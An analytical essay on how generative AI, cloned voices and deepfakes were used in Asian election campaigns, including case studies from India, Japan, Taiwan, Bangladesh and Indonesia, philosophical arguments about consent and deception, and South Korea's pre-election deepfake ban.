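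One interviewee told The Diplomat that AI had let parties produce up to twenty times as much digital content with the same staff, but that their costs had not fallen because they were investing more in technology. According to a DGAP policy paper, Indian parties spent about $50 million on AI material in 2024, out of election spending of $16 billion (about 0.3%). The $50 million is an estimate by Shukla and Schneier, whose essay, *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (Schneier on Security), argues that AI was a net positive for Indian democracy because campaigns used it mainly to connect with voters. Campaigns did mostly use it that way, but the essay gives little weight to the people who thought the candidate was really calling them.

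Jadoun left political work after the second of the election's seven phases because of what parties were asking him to make. He told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, that by then "even a 10 year old kid" could clone a voice on a free website. Poor candidates can use a free tool, but all their opponents can use it too.

### A party without money in West Bengal

The Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), offers the best Indian test of the equaliser claim. It led West Bengal's government for 34 years until 2011, then lost most of its support and, with it, most of its mainstream media coverage. On 25 March 2024 its state branch introduced Samata, an invented AI presenter whose name means equality. Her weekly news bulletins on the party's Facebook page and YouTube channel attacked the BJP and the Trinamool Congress (TMC), which governed the state.

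The engineers who built Samata were unpaid party volunteers, according to The Week's *CPI(M)’s transition from once protesting against computers to using AI Samata* (2024). Neither of the party's richer rivals had yet launched an AI campaign in the state, so the CPI(M) got press attention for being first. The party had once been known for opposing computers and was pleased to look modern.

Suman Nath, an anthropologist in Kolkata who studies political campaigning, thought Samata would do little for the CPI(M). He told The Week that people were talking about Samata and not about her message. For the 2019 general election, the BJP set up 50,000 WhatsApp groups in West Bengal, and a team of 10,000 helped its Facebook page there reach more than 20 million people. The TMC then hired a consultancy to catch up. A sustained campaign takes paid workers who post every day, and the CPI(M) could not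 afford them. It won no seats in the state in 2024.

Its lead in AI did not last either. Before the 2026 state election, the BJP's official accounts in West Bengal posted multiple AI-generated videos, many of them playing on Hindu voters' fears of Muslims, according to the fact-checking site Alt News.

The CPI(M) was slower to adopt AI in Kerala, the southern state it then governed. Its state secretary warned in February 2025 that AI would concentrate wealth and put most people out of work, according to The South First's *AI and CPI(M)* (2025). By March 2026, ahead of the state's April election, the Left, Congress and the BJP were all using AI videos, according to *AI-Generated Videos Used to Manipulate Voters in Kerala Elections* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents. Waghre notes that personalised AI outreach also returned in the Bihar state election of late 2025, and that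 its persuasive effect remains unclear.

The most successful newcomer of 2026 was already famous. In Tamil Nadu, the film star Vijay led a party founded in 2024 and used holograms to address several constituencies at once. A hologram of an unknown candidate would not have drawn the same crowds. Vijay was the state's chief minister by September, when OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Impersonates Tamil Nadu Chief Minister in Financial Scam* (2026) recorded a fraud that used his likeness.

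### Politicians too ill to campaign

The CPI(M) in West Bengal also made the clearest Asian example of an avatar for someone who could no longer campaign. Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister, was 80, had a chronic lung disease and had not appeared in public since a rally in February 2019. On 4 May 2024, during the general election, the party posted a video of just over two minutes in which his avatar criticised the TMC over corruption and jobs, and the BJP over rising prices and political funding.

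Twelve volunteers worked on the avatar for ten days, using Bhattacharjee's old speeches, according to The Week (2024). The party stated in Bengali in its post that the audio and video were made with AI. *CPI(M) 2024 video*, an entry by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, records that Bhattacharjee had consented to the use of his face and voice because of his ill health.

It is less certain whether Bhattacharjee approved the script. Samik Lahiri, a party leader involved in the project, said the idea was to make him say "what he would have spoken if he was healthy". That could mean Bhattacharjee had read and liked the text, or that his colleagues had guessed at his views. He died that August. Subhamoy Maitra, a political analyst at the Indian Statistical Institute, expected the video to appeal slightly to educated urban supporters and not at all to poorer voters. The video probably had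 little electoral value, but it cost almost nothing and let a sick man take part in a campaign he cared about.

Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress, is a clearer case from outside Asia. A degenerative brain disease had damaged her speech, and in July 2024 she addressed the House of Representatives in a clone of her earlier voice, which ElevenLabs had made from recordings of her speeches. She typed the words herself and was in the room as the device played them, so her approval was clear. For politicians in her position, a clone replaces an ability they have lost, and how much money they have matters much less.

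In guidance from June 2026, the Council of Europe lists accessibility features, translation and help for organisations with limited resources among the real opportunities of generative AI. A ban on all realistic synthetic speech before a vote would apply to a candidate like Wexton unless it made an exception.

### Front-runners in South Korea and Indonesia

South Korea's best-known authorised avatar belonged to a front-runner, Yoon Suk Yeol, the candidate of the main opposition People Power Party in the March 2022 presidential election. He recorded more than 3,000 sentences, about 20 hours of material, and a technology company used them to build "AI Yoon". Voters sent in questions, campaign staff wrote the replies, and the avatar delivered them in a cheekier style than Yoon's own. The series was popular with voters in their twenties and thirties, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes,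 real votes* (2026). Yoon won by less than one percentage point, so the avatar might have decided the result, as might almost anything else in his campaign.

AI Yoon made a stiff former prosecutor seem funny to young people, but it did not save a poor campaign money. Kim Dong-yeon, a former finance minister and minor candidate, had introduced his own AI spokesperson some weeks before Yoon's avatar appeared. It got much less attention, and he withdrew a week before the vote.

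When a committee of South Korea's National Assembly began to discuss AI in campaigns in November 2023, its members talked about how much money candidates might save, and at first preferred to allow synthetic material with a label. They later chose to ban it for the 90 days before a vote. Some politicians still complain that the ban takes away a cheap way to campaign.

In Indonesia, too, the most visible user was powerful. Prabowo Subianto was defence minister and a former general whom activists accused of human rights abuses. For the February 2024 presidential election, his campaign used the image generator Midjourney to make a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him. The cartoon appeared on billboards, on clothing and all over TikTok, and he won with about 58% of the vote. Nobody could have mistaken it for a photograph, so it didn't raise the problems of a realistic deepfake. Any illustrator could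 have drawn something similar for a small fee, and the main expense was putting it on billboards across the country.

Candidates for Indonesia's national and local legislatures also bought AI tools from consultants, and used them to produce speeches, slogans and pictures for posters. The founder of one service, Pemilu.AI, said that hundreds of candidates had bought it. About a quarter of a million people stood for legislative seats that year, so hundreds of buyers were a tiny share, though many other candidates probably used free tools without telling anyone.

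### An outsider in Tokyo

The strongest evidence for the equaliser claim comes from Japan. Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old AI engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024 as an independent with no party organisation. During the 17-day campaign, his avatar answered about 8,600 questions from voters on a 24-hour YouTube livestream. He came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes.

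Unlike AI Yoon, Anno's avatar generated its own replies using his published policies, so he could not approve each sentence in advance. This did him no visible harm. Viewers knew they were talking to a machine, and an odd answer was less of a risk for a candidate campaigning on his skill with AI than for most.

Anno's avatar received far fewer questions than he received votes, so most of his voters had never asked it anything. More of them had probably heard of him through news coverage of the avatar. A second candidate using the same software would have been less newsworthy. Anno could also build the avatar with friends, which few people without money can do.

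His later results are harder to attribute to novelty. He founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025. That July it won about 1.5 million votes in the national proportional ballot for the upper house and one seat, which Anno took. His avatar answered more than 20,000 questions during the campaign. In the lower house election of February 2026, the party won 11 of 465 seats. By then the avatar was a small part of its work. Team Mirai also used AI to collect and sort suggestions for its manifesto, and wrote software that explains bills to the public. Voters may have chosen it for its policies or its tone. Still, AI helped a party with few staff do the work of a larger one, and it won seats in both houses of parliament within a year of its founding.

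### Counting the uses

The nearest thing to a worldwide count is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland. It covers 215 incidents in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Political parties and candidates produced 25% of the incidents, and the source of 46% was unknown. CIVICUS reports that, of the incidents involving parties and candidates, 38% were beneficial and 16% focused on civic outreach or accessibility.

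The Panel's "beneficial" label seems to reflect how the media presented an incident. The Panel built its database from media coverage, and its summary refers to incidents "described as" harmful, while the press release from IPIE (2025) refers to incidents "portrayed as" harmful. Neither document sets out a test of benefit, such as whether voters learned anything. A candidate's avatar that received cheerful news coverage could presumably count as beneficial even if it had no effect.

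The percentages also rest on few incidents. A quarter of 215 is about 54, so 38% is about 20 incidents and 16% about nine, worldwide. Incident counts are a poor measure of use. India had 30 incidents in the database, the same number as the United States, while Indian companies were making tens of millions of calls. Harvard's Ash Center points out that much of what campaigns do with AI never reaches the press. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combined two other trackers of the 2024 elections and sorted the uses of AI they recorded into practices such as informing, campaigning, defaming and spoofing, but those trackers, too, recorded only what had come to public attention.

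In the available cases, established parties and incumbents used authorised clones and avatars far more, at least in volume. Neither study's headline findings include a count of uses by party budget, which would show this directly. Established parties and incumbents had voter lists, agencies, money for distribution and leaders whose voices people recognised. Voters don't recognise an unknown independent's voice, so they treat even a well-cloned call as another unwanted one.

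Small campaigns may still lose more from a ban than large ones. The BJP can replace its AI calls with 20,000 call-centre operators, and Yoon's party could have hired comedians. Anno had no staff who could have answered 8,600 questions, and Bhattacharjee could not have gone back to holding rallies. A uniform ban would mostly remove calls and videos from large parties, which have other ways to reach voters, but it would also remove the few cases where the technology made a real difference.

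## Deceptive fakes, and cases that consent does not settle

The lawmakers who wrote Asia's deepfake rules were worried about forgeries like the fake boycott message in Imran Khan's voice, not a sick man's avatar in West Bengal. Several other forgeries are well documented, and they differ in whom they misled and how much they depended on AI.

### Who was misled, and about what

In August 2023, five months before Taiwan's presidential election, several news organisations received an email offering an "inside story" about Lai Ching-te, the vice president and the ruling party's candidate. It included a 58-second recording of a man who sounded like Ko Wen-je, the candidate of the smaller Taiwan People's Party. The speaker criticised Lai's recent trip to the United States and alleged that Lai's team had paid people $800 each to attend a welcome party. Ko's party denied that he had said any of it.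 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau concluded that the file was most likely synthetic, according to Li's *Seeing is not believing*. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the bureau used detection software from an American company.

Anyone who believed the recording would have been wrong about what Ko had said and probably about Lai's crowds. The sender presumably wrote to journalists because a leak looks more credible in a newspaper. Taiwan had passed a law on election deepfakes that May, but it protects candidates only after the official election notice, usually 40 to 120 days before the vote. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) gives the Ko recording as an example of a fake that came too early for the law to apply.

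In Bangladesh, a common lie was that a candidate had dropped out. On 7 January 2024, the day of the general election, a Facebook video appeared to show Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent in the Gaibandha-1 constituency, withdrawing and asking people to vote for Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. Raso, in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, traced the picture to a photograph on her Facebook profile. The lips did not match the words, and the voice was nothing like hers, but comments such as "Good news" suggest that many viewers believed the video. Its claim was somewhat plausible because the fake Nigar said she was respecting the prime minister's decision, and the prime minister's party really had stood aside in that seat under a deal with the Jatiya Party.

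*How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* (Aman, 2024) reports that another Facebook page, launched on the same day as the one that spread Nigar's video, posted a very similar fake of Beauty Begum. Begum was an independent in a different seat, and her main rival was also from the Jatiya Party. Nigar won her seat. Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, and BOOM (2024) thought it might be impossible to work out how much the video had hurt her. Begum also complained that a fake Facebook account in her name had announced her withdrawal, which did not require AI.

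It happened again at the next election, in February 2026. On the eve of the vote, an AI-generated video showed Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, another independent, withdrawing in favour of his rival from the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. Angur denied it in several Facebook videos. Somebody then posted the opposite rumour, that the rival had withdrawn in favour of Angur (Rahman, *Night of rumours*).

South Korea held local elections on 1 June 2022, three weeks after Yoon Suk Yeol became president. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that some candidates from his People Power Party used an avatar of him to make fake videos in which he seemed to endorse them. Yoon had agreed to an avatar for his own campaign, but that did not mean he endorsed these candidates. A real endorsement would also have been a scandal, because South Korean law requires a sitting president to stay neutral in elections. The National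 Election Commission could do little, since the election law then had no penalty for such videos.

In February 2026 Park Seong-jin, a Democratic Party hopeful for mayor of Nam District in Ulsan, posted a video styled as a television news report, which said that TIME magazine had chosen him as "the person to lead Nam District, Ulsan". The report was false, and its anchor's face and voice were AI-generated. The election commission complained to the police on 9 February that Park had spread false information, and he withdrew from the race two weeks later. Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first police report under the deepfake provisions, although OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) records charges against three people during the 2025 presidential campaign.

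Park's video misled local voters about an endorsement, apparently without imitating any real person. Its subject was Park himself, who had approved every word. A rule against impersonating real people might therefore miss it, and a rule that required only the consent of the person concerned would miss it too.

### How common such fakes were

AI-made fakes were a small part of the false material that circulated during the 2024 elections. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) analysed 258 fact-checks that BOOM published on India's general election between March and May. Twelve concerned AI-made material, including nine voice clones, while 111 concerned old or unrelated pictures and videos passed off as new. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at IIT Jodhpur built one of the detection tools, had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes but processed about 800 to 1,000. He thought deepfakes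 in Hindi and other Indian languages were still too expensive for most forgers because most of the research had been done on English, but that obstacle has largely gone.

Taiwan's fact-checkers had a similar experience. One of the few AI fakes Li describes began as genuine footage of Lai saying two opposition parties did not represent mainstream opinion. The forger edited it so that Lai seemed to say they did. AI probably generated or altered the voice, which did not match his lips, but most of the deception came from ordinary editing.

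Fact-checkers see only what reaches them, but Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard studied what people in India forwarded to each other. About 400 WhatsApp users in three villages let researchers collect content from more than 1,000 groups. Among over 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, fewer than a dozen, or about one in 200, were recognisably made with generative AI. Some of these were deceptive, such as pictures of futuristic buildings presented as real Indian projects, and others were jokes or inspirational clips. The villages were not a representative sample, the election was still six months away, and AI-written text is hard to recognise. Garimella also told Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times, which had done little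 to stop it.

Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, counts 219 AI-made items among BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or 20.5%, up from 8.35% in 2024. Many had nothing to do with elections. BOOM classed 78 as "slop", including pictures of foreign celebrities at a Hindu festival. Its 77 fact-checks on the Bihar state election of late 2025 included nine deepfakes of political leaders. Alt News checked 39 AI-made videos and images in 2025, ten of which involved political parties.

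Bangladesh has the fullest recent count. Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* (2026) combines the work of nine fact-checking organisations, which debunked 528 false claims about the election between December 2025 and 20 February 2026. About 12% were AI-made, close to the figure for Bihar. A separate count by the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, cited in Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026), found nearly 97 AI-generated items on Facebook before the vote. More than half of all the false claims in Raso's data were simple graphics that imitated a news outlet's design. At least seven politicians and other prominent figures cited fake graphics of this kind on talk shows as if they were real, according to Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* (2026).

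False claims in Bangladesh peaked in the 48 hours before polling, when campaigning was illegal. Raso counts 95 false claims about the election in those two days, but only 11 AI-made items on any political subject. A ban on synthetic media just before the vote would therefore not have covered most of the false claims.

All these figures are shares of what fact-checkers chose to check, so they can rise just because fact-checkers start looking harder for AI. South Korea's numbers are much larger. Its election commission requested the deletion of 10,510 deepfake posts during the 2025 presidential election, and of 8,832 by 20 May 2026, two weeks before local elections. But the law there also forbids realistic clips that supporters make to praise a candidate, so many of those posts may not have deceived anybody about anything important.

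Researchers disagree about why there were so few deceptive fakes in 2024. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Indian creators said they mostly wanted to persuade and often made their use of AI obvious, because a deceptive fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. The researchers attribute the low numbers more to these social pressures than to poor technology. Waghre thinks the parties lacked the tools and capacity, and were not showing restraint. The rise in 2025 fits his view better, since the tools improved that year while the legal risks, if anything, grew. People who make propaganda for a living also have a reason to describe themselves as careful, so the interviews probably understate the problem.

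### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Forgeries also help politicians dismiss embarrassing but genuine recordings as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage. It grows as the public learns how good fakes have become, so warnings about deepfakes can add to it.

In April 2023, for example, the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu released two audio clips attributed to Palanivel Thiagarajan, finance minister in the state's Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) government. In the first, a voice like his accused members of his own party of illegally amassing a fortune. In the second, a clearer recording, the speaker criticised the party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan called the clips fabricated and said machines could now easily produce such recordings. Independent experts consulted by the news site Rest of World disagreed about the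 first clip but judged the second authentic. If they were right, he had blamed AI for his own words. The denial did him limited good, because the chief minister moved him out of the finance ministry within weeks.

Waghre reports that the head of the BJP's online campaign unit also tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic. Other false accusations are sincere. In November 2023 Narendra Modi complained of a deepfake that showed him dancing, but the video was real footage of a man who looks like him.

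The main study on the subject is *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read an invented response from the politician. Some politicians apologised or stayed silent, while others falsely called the story misinformation, either to cast doubt on what was true or to rally supporters against opponents they accused of lying. Both kinds of false denial won back more support than an apology or silence, even among voters of the other party. The denials worked when people had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had seen it on video.

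The result for video is reassuring, but it may not last. The participants were tested before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake video of a politician, and a similar group today might more readily believe a claim that a video is AI-generated. Moreover, Thiagarajan's clips were audio, which is easier to fake than video and gives listeners less to check.

Authorities cannot always determine whether a video is fake. When a 2023 video appeared to show Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan, entering a hotel room with a woman, the police could not prove it was fake, according to Lin. A politician in that position cannot prove that a fake video is fake, and could also safely deny a real one.

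### Leaders who are dead

A dead politician can neither consent to a deepfake nor deny what it says. Before Indonesia's election of February 2024, a video showed Suharto, the authoritarian president who ruled for three decades until 1998 and died in 2008, asking people to vote for Golkar, the party that had kept him in power. Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of Golkar, posted the video with a note that it was made with AI, which had cloned Suharto's face and voice. It drew 4.7 million views on X alone, according to *Deepfakes in an election year* (Ong, 2024).

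Most adults in Indonesia knew that Suharto was dead, and the note said how the video was made, so few can have thought that he had recorded it. But they could not know whether he would have said it. Golkar had spent years presenting itself as a reformed party, and two of his children had left it for a rival in the 2010s. Since his own family could not agree on which party deserved the Suharto name, a party official's guess about what he would have said is very weak evidence.

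The clearest Indian example is a deepfake of M. Karunanidhi, who was chief minister of Tamil Nadu five times, led the DMK for almost fifty years and died in 2018. In January 2024 he appeared on a large screen at the launch of a colleague's memoir, in his dark glasses and yellow shawl, and spoke for eight minutes. Al Jazeera reported that it was his third such appearance in six months, and that the party had approved the script. The audience knew he was dead, and many were probably glad to see him.

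The avatar praised the leadership of M.K. Stalin, Karunanidhi's son, who was then both party leader and chief minister, so the speech flattered the people who had approved it. Similarly, in the 2024 general election, the Congress candidate Vijay Vasanth used a video in which his late father, who had held the same seat, asked voters to support him. An heir is the natural person to look after a dead parent's reputation, but an heir who is running for office has a strong reason to decide that the parent would have approved.

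Parties have long put dead founders on posters and told voters what those founders would have wanted, and voters discount such claims. An avatar is different because it delivers new sentences as if the founder had chosen them, about events the founder did not live to see. Using a clone only to repeat an old speech or read out a letter the founder wrote would avoid most of this problem.

Requiring the family's approval also gives the family a veto that a party might abuse. In 2025 one of the BJP's opponents published synthetic content in which Modi's late mother criticised him, plainly without his consent. If an heir's permission is what matters, her avatar was wrong and Karunanidhi's was fine. Many people would agree, but the rule would also let a family make a dead relative praise its politicians and stop anyone else from making the relative criticise them.

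### A voter's name and a borrowed language

Living politicians can approve their own clones, but an approved clone can still mislead voters. In India in 2024, for example, many voters mistook personalised calls made with clones for real calls from the candidate.

When voters get a printed letter that begins with their first name and ends with a copied signature, they know the candidate didn't write it personally, because they have received such letters for decades. A defender of the calls might compare them to these letters, but in 2024 very few Indian voters had ever heard of a cloned call. Once the calls are familiar, they may deceive nobody. Until then, an opening notice that the voice is AI-generated would make them no more deceptive than the letters.

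A cloned voice in a foreign language raises a similar question. Manoj Tiwari's Haryanvi video in 2020 gave migrants in Delhi his party's usual message, but a politician who speaks a community's dialect also claims some connection with it. In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, used cloned calls to tell residents about city jobs and events in languages including Mandarin and Yiddish, which he does not speak. He said people stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin, so the calls had misled them about him even though the information about jobs was true.

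Translation does not need this pretence. At an event in Varanasi in December 2023, Modi spoke in Hindi and told the Tamil speakers in the audience to listen to an AI translation through earphones. They got the same benefit as Tiwari's viewers, and they knew they were hearing an AI translation.

### What consent covers and what honesty covers

Requiring consent protects politicians' interest in controlling their own faces and voices, and in deciding which promises the public may hold them to. Voters have a separate interest in not being tricked while they make up their minds, and a politician's consent cannot waive it. In the same way, a shop owner's approval of a misleading price tag does not make it acceptable to mislead customers.

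A fake that does not deceive its audience can still use someone's voice without consent. In July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a satirist linked to Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang, published a video about contaminated cooking oil, narrated in a voice nearly indistinguishable from that of Lai, who was by then president. The narrator introduces himself as a cancer-causing chemical, so hardly anyone could have mistaken the video for a real speech. According to Lin, the president's office argued that parody is protected but using a person's voice without permission is not.

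Philosophers differ on which side of this distinction matters more. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter argues that deepfakes are not wrong in themselves. She judges them by whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what the maker intended. But she argues that their distinctive wrong is using someone's likeness to portray them in a way they would be unwilling to be portrayed, because face and voice are so closely tied to identity. This explains why Ko was wronged even if no journalist believed the recording.

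Her argument is harder to apply to politicians. Few of them would choose to be satirised, and if that alone made a deepfake wrong, Wei's video would be as wrong as the Ko recording. Voters need to be able to mock the powerful without permission. Her argument is also less useful for judging the personalised calls, where the person portrayed is delighted with the result. Deception does matter in her account, but as something deepfakes share with other lies.

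Regina Rini and Leah Cohen identify another wrong to the speaker in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), "illocutionary wronging", which means forcing people to make statements they would rather not make in order to correct a fake. Nigar had to spend polling day telling her supporters that she was still a candidate. She would not have been free to ignore the video even if most people had seen through it.

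In an earlier paper, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Rini considers the harm to everybody else. She argues that recordings settle disputes about what someone said and also discourage lying, because anyone who lies about a public event risks being contradicted by a tape. If people stop trusting recordings, that pressure weakens. The same loss of trust creates the liar's dividend, and consent does not prevent it. A party that publishes realistic film of speeches its leader never gave makes the next genuine recording a little easier to deny, even if the leader approved the film.

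Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), replies that recordings were never trustworthy on their own. People have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and pictures were credible because of social practices, such as newspapers checking where a picture came from and punishing staff who cheated. On this view, the remedy is to maintain those practices. The fake boycott in Pakistan gives him some support, since voters could compare it with a denial from an account they already trusted. Rini's worry remains strong for leaked recordings, which usually come from an unnamed source and are how the public learns much of what politicians say in private.

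In a 2024 essay in *Nature*, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who used to lead Twitter's work on ethics in machine learning, used the word "softfake" for images, video or audio altered to make a candidate more appealing, often by the candidate's own team. Her examples included Prabowo Subianto's cuddly cartoon in Indonesia, which helped to distract young voters from allegations about his army career, and clips of South Asian candidates singing or speaking languages they did not know. She argued that softfakes can also manipulate voters, but that rules aimed at malicious outsiders overlook them.

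One reply is that campaigns have always done this. Retouched portraits and professional speechwriters also make candidates more appealing than they are, and opponents were free to remind Indonesians of Prabowo's record. Chowdhury is right that consent should not end the discussion, but her word is too broad to guide a rule. Daepp and colleagues separate obvious uses of AI from hidden ones, and promotional uses from derogatory ones. Her examples fall on both sides of the first distinction. Voters who liked Prabowo's cartoon knew that it was a drawing, but a voter who is charmed by a candidate's fluent Haryanvi and thinks the candidate learned it has been misled.

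## The case for a ban before the vote: South Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore avoid most of these questions during a campaign by banning the clips altogether. Just before a vote, neither country allows anyone to publish a realistic synthetic video of a candidate saying something they never said, even with the candidate's approval. Defenders of such bans know that they also restrict honest candidates, but think they are justified anyway.

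### Why ban honest clips too

The usual argument for a ban before the vote is that a correction spreads more slowly than a fake and reaches fewer people, so a fake released on the last day can do its damage before anyone answers it. Gandhi's fact-check of the forged Khan boycott call appeared after Pakistan's polls had closed, and Abdullah Nahid Nigar was still denying her withdrawal while people in her constituency were voting. A court can punish the forger months later, but it will rarely order a new election.

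Timing alone justifies stopping only forgeries, many of which were already illegal. The reason to ban honest clips as well is that officials have to work fast in those last days. Suppose a video of Mira Tan turns up two days before the vote. Under a rule against deception, an official has to ask her campaign whether she approved it, decide whether to believe the answer, and judge how viewers would understand the clip. Under a ban, the official only has to establish that the video is synthetic, realistic and meant to influence the vote.

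A ban also spares election officials from judging which videos mislead voters. If they decide during a campaign that one party's video is misleading and another's is not, the losing side will accuse them of partisanship, sometimes with reason. The ban also partly answers Regina Rini's worry about recordings, since voters have more reason to trust footage of candidates in weeks when no campaign may publish synthetic footage.

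South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, made the government's case on 14 April 2026, fifty days before local elections. Ministers had brought forward their pre-election meeting by more than a month because of AI-made false news, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Government gives full support to transparent and fair election management* (2026). Kim said that fabricated scenes and statements were circulating as if they were real. He argued that they damaged public trust in elections as well as the candidate under attack, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished* (2026).

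He also said that fake news was a crime, not free expression. That is easy to accept for a forgery but much harder for a labelled clip that the candidate approved. Yet his interior minister, Yoon Ho-jung, said the same day that campaigning with AI was illegal with or without a label.

### From labels to a ban

South Korean lawmakers at first preferred labels to a ban, partly because AI might make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, who sat on the National Assembly committee that discussed the subject and now leads the People Power Party, helped change their minds. He argued that the law could not easily define the scope of fake videos and that the potential for abuse was large, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

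A subcommittee discussed the bill on 24 November 2023 but did not agree on it, and there was talk of dropping it. Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* reports that the subcommittee unanimously approved a compromise on 4 December. The compromise banned everyone from using deepfakes in campaigning in the 90 days before an election and let campaigns use labelled ones at other times. The subcommittee's chairman, Kim Young-bae of the Democratic Party, said he had expected more controversy.

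The full Assembly passed the compromise on 20 December 2023, and it became Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. From 90 days before a vote until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post deepfakes for campaigning. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (about $7,700 to $38,000 at the time), according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Outside the 90 days, campaigns must label the material as virtual or face a fine of up to 10 million won, and the penalties are heavier if an unlabelled clip also spreads false information. Article 82-8 took effect on 29 January 2024, so the first ban lasted about ten weeks before the general election of 10 April.

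Lawmakers took the 90-day figure from an existing rule that stops members of the Assembly from publishing reports on their own work just before an election. The figure is unrelated to how long a correction takes. If the worry is that a fake cannot be corrected before the vote, a ban of a week or two would deal with most of it, because the victim of a fake that appears eleven weeks before the vote has plenty of time to reply. South Korea forbids the publication of new opinion polls for only the last six days.

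South Korean lawmakers also looked to the United States. Kim Young-bae cited California's 60-day window before an election and Texas's 30-day one. California's law covered materially deceptive recordings of candidates distributed with malice, and exempted clips that carried a clear disclosure. Texas's covered videos made with intent to deceive. South Korea adopted a longer window and left out the requirement of deceit.

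Jang's point about definitions is a good reason not to write a law that separates abusive fakes from harmless ones. But a ban still depends on what counts as AI, as realistic and as campaigning, and the National Election Commission has since had to work that out.

### What counts as a deepfake

The commission published its answers in an appendix to its *Casebook on Political Laws* (2026), a guide for the local elections of 3 June 2026. It defines a deepfake as sound, images, video or the like that is made with AI or similar technology and is hard to tell from reality. The rule doesn't cover plain text, so a candidate may publish a speech that a chatbot wrote, or even a screenshot of it.

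Editing software is harder to classify. The commission does not normally apply the ban to programs that the user operates by hand, and gives Photoshop and Paint as examples. But pictures made with an advanced version that includes AI functions can fall under the ban. Photoshop has had generative tools since 2023, so the distinction is already awkward. Two campaign workers could produce the same picture of a packed stadium, one by hand and the other by typing a prompt, and mislead voters equally, but only the one who typed would clearly break Article 82-8. The handmade picture might still be illegal as a false statement.

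The commission decides whether a clip is hard to tell from reality by considering how it would look to a casual viewer. It does not ask whether someone could spot the fake by studying it closely, or by knowing about deepfakes or the events in question. It also disregards labels, so a clip can break the ban even if a caption identifies it as AI-generated throughout. The reasoning seems to be that a caption doesn't make the clip itself less realistic. Somebody can also crop a caption out, and viewers who join late may miss it, as some must have done during Khan's livestream. But this approach holds a campaign that labels its video properly responsible for what other people might do to it.

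A cartoon is the obvious way around the realism test, and one like Prabowo's would probably be safe by itself. Adding the candidate's voice makes it riskier, even if the recording is genuine. The commission then considers the whole clip, including the words, where and to whom the candidate seems to be speaking, and what the drawing looks like. The ban applies if people could mistake the situation for a real one. For example, a cartoon of a candidate apparently taking a phone call from the president might convince listeners that the call took place.

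The ban covers only campaigning, meaning acts intended to get somebody elected or defeated. Giving an opinion about an election does not count, and the courts judge an act as a voter would have understood it at the time. Parties may therefore use deepfakes for their ordinary business or to encourage people to vote, as long as they do not promote anybody, and sitting legislators may use them to report on their work. Once the ban period begins (5 March in 2026), campaigns must delete even labelled clips that they posted lawfully beforehand.

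The commission adds that its guidance is general and that the facts of a case may lead to a different result. Such a caveat is normal in official guidance, but it is a problem when the maximum sentence is seven years. The rules may also be less precise than the Article 19 test requires, since a volunteer with a cartoon and a voice recording would have trouble knowing what the law allows.

### The candidate's own clone

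The ban has no exception for candidates who clone themselves. It applies to "anyone", and the commission's guidance mentions neither consent nor authorship as a defence. The omission was deliberate. When the subcommittee reached its agreement, Kim Young-bae told reporters that the ban would cover everyone, "including the candidates themselves".

AI Yoon would therefore be illegal today during the last three months of a campaign, as would the fake endorsements that some of Yoon's party colleagues made with an avatar of him. Lawmakers had seen the technology used both with and without his approval within half a year, which may help explain why they distrusted it.

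The ban takes less away from South Korean candidates than it would from Indian ones, because South Korea already restricts so much campaigning. In 2026 the official campaign lasted 13 days, and candidates could send mass text messages only eight times. Campaigners who telephoned voters had to speak to them personally, and could play a recording of the candidate only if the voter agreed. The personalised calls that Indian companies sold by the million would have been illegal in South Korea even if the candidate had recorded every one.

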